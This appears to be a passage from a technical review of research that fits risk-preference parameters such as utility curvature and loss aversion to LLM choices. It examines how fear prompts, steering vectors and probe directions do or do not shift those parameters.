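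In the main test, the model chose between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was between 15% below and 15% above the sure amount. A separate test of loss aversion offered coin flips that could win or lose between $5 and $14. The researchers fitted the probability of accepting a coin flip as:

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G·G + β_L·L)

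G is the possible gain and L is the possible loss. The ratio λ = −β_L/β_G measures how many dollars of extra gain make up for one more dollar of loss.

| | No emotion | Fear prompts | Fear vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between a gamble and a sure amount | Switch sharply where the expected values are equal | Almost never the gamble | Fewer gambles, but still more when the gamble is better |
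| Utility curvature, ρ | About 1 | Below 1, and unstable across wordings | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the dose rises |
| Weight on stated probabilities | Close to the stated odds | Low even for high probabilities | Too low for small and moderate probabilities |
| Loss aversion, λ | About 1 | Impossible to estimate at medium strength | Rises from about 1 to 1.5 as the dose rises |

Under the medium fear prompt, the model refused every coin flip, so the data contained no information about λ. To draw a line on the graph anyway, the researchers set λ to about 1.05 times the largest ratio of gain to loss the model had refused. Because the model refused everything, this value is 1.05 × 14/5 = 2.94 and depends only on which coin flips the researchers offered.

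The near-universal refusal of gain-only gambles is also less extreme than it sounds. The main test has 80 combinations of odds and relative expected value. Ignoring rounding, a perfectly consistent chooser with ρ = 0.8 would accept the gamble in only 6 of them, and one with any ρ below about 0.72 would accept none. We therefore can't tell from the refusals whether they reflect a moderate fall in ρ or a fixed rule against gambling. Prizes two or three times larger would have made the difference visible.

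The gradual fall in ρ under the vectors is much closer to what a parameter-like direction should produce, but the fear vectors also changed the probability weights and λ. They added a bias against gambling as well, so that the model accepted even a small possible loss only when offered an extra gain. At high doses, choices became less sensitive to expected value, as they would with a lower τ.

The separate fits also don't show that ρ itself fell. For gambles with one prize, a 19% rise in β, the weighting function's pessimism parameter, would move the indifference points by the same amount as a fall in ρ from 0.95 to 0.8.

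The researchers also steered only the reasoning, not the final answer. At a fairly large dose, this changed some details but produced broadly the same shifts, so much of the vector's influence on choices seems to come through the text the model writes. This may be how a constant vector interacts with the options' values. It makes the model write fearfully, and later tokens then draw on that text much as they would on a persona.

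In that case, the effect could still come from the wording of the model's own reasoning. Pasting the steered reasoning into an unsteered run would test this. If the refitted ρ is the same as under steering, the text is enough to explain the change.

Even a clean change in ρ would have limited meaning, because the researchers built the vectors to represent emotions, not risk. Vectors built the same way for sadness, anger and disgust changed how much the model gave away, how severely it punished and how harshly it condemned. A fear vector that lowers ρ shows that activity related to fear can affect risky choice, but not that the network has a separate setting for risk.

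The vectors also had smaller and less reliable effects than the prompts across tasks and models. In Olmo3-7B, the prompts separated the fitted values of ρ more cleanly than the vectors did. The researchers steered only towards each emotion, so they did not test whether steering away from it would have raised ρ.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, found that vectors changed preferences more reliably than personas did. They asked open-weight models to divide a pot of money with another player who could not punish a mean offer. If the model gives away a share p, its utility is:

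v(p) = (1 − p) − a·max(1 − 2p, 0) − e·max(2p − 1, 0)

The parameter a measures dislike of getting more than the other player, and e measures dislike of getting less. A third parameter measures noise, so the fit can separate a change in preferences from a change in consistency.

Below an equal split, giving away more lowers the model's utility by 1 per unit of p and raises it by 2a, so an equal split is best when a is above 0.5. The estimates of a were between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with usable fits, compared with 0.42 for people in an earlier meta-analysis. Counting choices can mislead here too. If steering lowered a from 2 to 1, the best offer would still be an equal split, and the weaker preference would show only in the scatter of offers around it.

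Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters. Tak and colleagues had the same problem with their fear prompts, although Gemma 3 had not been given a persona.

Control vectors (the paper's term for steering vectors) reliably moved models towards keeping more of the money, and so did disguising the task, for example as a currency exchange. Personas had a more limited effect. In a job-search task that measured patience, the models' choices were less consistent and steering worked less well.

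The personas probably explain much of the difference from Tak and colleagues' results. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, such as a warm, meticulous 54-year-old secretary who mentors younger colleagues. That description gives little guidance on how to divide $510. The fear prompts, in contrast, specified which emotion the model should act out. Whether a prompt or a vector has the larger effect therefore depends on the prompt's instructions. If a persona hardly changes the fitted parameters, researchers have very little change to locate.

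### What a change in bet size can show

Lee and colleagues had six models play a slot machine that pays three times the bet with a 30% chance and nothing otherwise, so the player loses 10% of each bet on average. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet between $5 and $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games.

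Free betting also allows larger bets, so the researchers separated the effect of choosing the bet from the effect of bet size in Llama-3.1-8B. With a fixed bet of $70, the model went bankrupt in 2% of games. The rate rose to 5% when the model could choose one bet of up to $70 for the whole game, and to 85% when it could choose a new bet every round, even though its average bet was then $31. With the fixed bet, Llama usually stopped after a loss, but when it could change the bet, it always bet again.

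In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximize their reward did not change it. The increase came mostly from the closed models. It was 3.7 percentage points for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma-2-9B, the two models whose activations the researchers studied. In a small slot machine test, however, the goal prompt raised Gemma's average bet from 5.1% to 21.6% of its balance.

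Lee and colleagues tried to change this fraction, the bet ratio, by steering. It isn't a fitted parameter, and it combines at least two decisions, whether to play and how much to bet. The goal prompt reduced the share of decisions in which Gemma stopped playing from 64% to 6%. If stopping counts as a bet of zero, the average among actual bets rose only from about 14% to 23% of the balance, and the rest of the increase in the bet ratio came from playing more often.

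The bet ratio can't be used to measure ρ either. Suppose a chooser knows the true odds and maximizes the expected utility of its balance after one round, with u(x) = x^ρ. It should bet nothing if ρ is below about 1.1 and everything if ρ is higher. ρ alone therefore can't explain a moderate bet, but a mistaken estimate of the odds can. For example, a chooser with ρ = 0.5 that overestimates the chance of winning as 40% would bet about 21% of its balance. A direction that raised this estimate would increase the bet ratio without changing ρ.

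The betting direction described earlier, derived from bold and cautious bets at similar balances, clearly has a causal effect on how much Gemma bets. Each unit of dose raised Gemma's bet ratio by 4.6 percentage points on average, 4.4 standard deviations above the average effect of random directions. But the result does not show whether the direction changed Gemma's attitude to risk, its estimate of the odds, its willingness to keep playing or its preference for large numbers.

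The effect also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Gemma's bet ratio rose by 3.6 points per unit of dose with the original prompt, 4.7 points with the goal instruction added, and 2.2 points with the instruction to maximize reward. A floor effect could explain part of this difference. A model that hardly bets has little room to bet less at negative doses, which makes the slope shallower, so the goal instruction could steepen the slope by raising betting. But a floor effect can't explain all of it, because the instruction to maximize reward also tends to raise betting, yet it lowered the slope.

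This looks like the kind of interaction that a constant bias would not produce. But the pattern did not hold in Llama, where the slope was lower with the goal instruction than with the reward instruction. That difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers dropped the highest dose and the unreadable replies.

The transfer test is harder to reconcile with a general attitude to risk. Three of the ten combinations of direction and task did not shift Gemma's choices as predicted. All three involved a wheel game in which Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

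However, the researchers predicted the sign of each effect from the angles between the directions, so an effect "as predicted" could be a decrease in risk-taking. The direction for larger slot-machine bets made Gemma choose risky investments less often, and the direction for riskier investments made it bet less on the slot machine. Both results count as successes, although a direction that acted like ρ should have increased risk-taking in both games.

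### Directions that predict and directions that move

Lee and colleagues trained a regression to predict betting from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. After accounting for the balance and the round, the regression explained 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's bet ratio and 11% in Llama's.

Steering along the regression's direction did not change the bets, even at the six layers where steering along the direction derived from bold and cautious bets did. Swapping the layer-22 state between prompts also had no detectable effect. With the state from the goal prompt, Gemma bet 7% to 8% of its balance, statistically indistinguishable from the 5.1% it bet without a goal and far below the 21.6% it bet with one.

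Lee and colleagues conclude that reading risk and setting the bet use different directions, but one of their control experiments complicates this. When they fitted the regression to Gemma's raw activations instead of the sparse features, steering along the resulting direction raised the bets from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They didn't compare this result with random directions, but it suggests that the problem was the sparse features and not the use of a predictive direction.

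A good predictor may also be a poor steering direction because a probe can give weight to numbers that the persona doesn't change. For example, a bold persona might raise one number in the residual stream by 1 compared with a second persona and leave another number alone. Both numbers also vary with the size of the stakes, which gives them a correlation of 0.9. The best linear probe takes the first number and subtracts 0.9 times the second, because this cancels most of the variation caused by the stakes. The mean difference between the personas is (1, 0), but the probe's direction is (1, −0.9).

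Adding the probe's direction therefore also lowers the second number, which the network might treat as smaller stakes. The subtraction helps the probe detect the persona but is unrelated to how the persona affects choices.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. λ, which earlier stood for loss aversion, now sets how much to ignore the variation within classes. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for this variation, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

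They tried 13 values of λ, as well as the mean difference itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they chose steering strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could appear better just because it disrupted the model more.

In every combination of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness, but worked about as well for sentiment.

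None of these concepts involved risk, and probes can steer well in some cases, as Gilg and colleagues showed for task preferences in Gemma. But if a probe predicts ρ across personas and steering along it has no effect, researchers should try the mean difference before concluding that the network doesn't use the information. Steering along the mean difference won't always have an effect either. The direction for realized outcomes came from a contrast between matched prompts, and steering along it did not change the median bet.

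The mean difference is stronger but may be less selective, because part of its effect may come from the wording, option values and response habits mixed into it. Sadeghi and Becker measured how strongly each direction changed one outcome, but not how selectively. A study of risk would need to refit ρ, τ and b under both kinds of direction, at doses with equal side effects, and might find that the weaker direction changes ρ more selectively.

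### Matching results to readings

A change in b needs one more test, because it could come from higher value estimates for gambles or from a push towards the word "gamble". Adding the direction at the sure amount's tokens instead can distinguish these two explanations. The model should choose the sure amount more often if the direction represents value, but should still gamble more if the direction pushes towards gambling.

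The table applies to a direction computed as bold minus cautious. "Dominated gambles" are worse than the sure amount at every positive ρ.

| Result of steering and refitting | Reading it favors | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| ρ rises at positive doses and falls at negative ones, τ and b barely change, and a second task gives the same result | Parameter-like | Whether unrelated choices also change, and whether the model's written reasoning is enough to produce the effect |
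| b rises, and adding the direction at the sure amount's tokens favors the sure amount | Altered value estimates | Whether the direction's score follows the value of each option without steering |
| ρ changes for gambles in one setting but not for the same gambles in another | Altered value estimates | Whether the model assumes different odds in the two settings |
| The model writes more boldly but makes the same choices | Prompt content | Whether another direction can change choices at the same layers and doses |
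| ρ changes only when the vector acts on the written reasoning | Prompt content, in the model's own words | Whether differently worded reasoning with the same fitted ρ gives the same score |
| b rises wherever researchers add the direction, and the model accepts dominated gambles | None of the three, since a push towards an answer is enough | Whether the effect survives new answer labels |
| τ falls at both positive and negative doses, and random directions do the same | None of the three, since general disruption is enough | Whether any effect remains at lower doses |
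| ρ, probability weights, loss aversion and b all change together | No single reading, since a broad state such as fear could change them all | Whether a joint fit with two-prize gambles still needs a new ρ |
| The model accepts or refuses everything | None, because the data cannot identify the parameters | Whether a lower dose or a wider range of prizes gives mixed choices |
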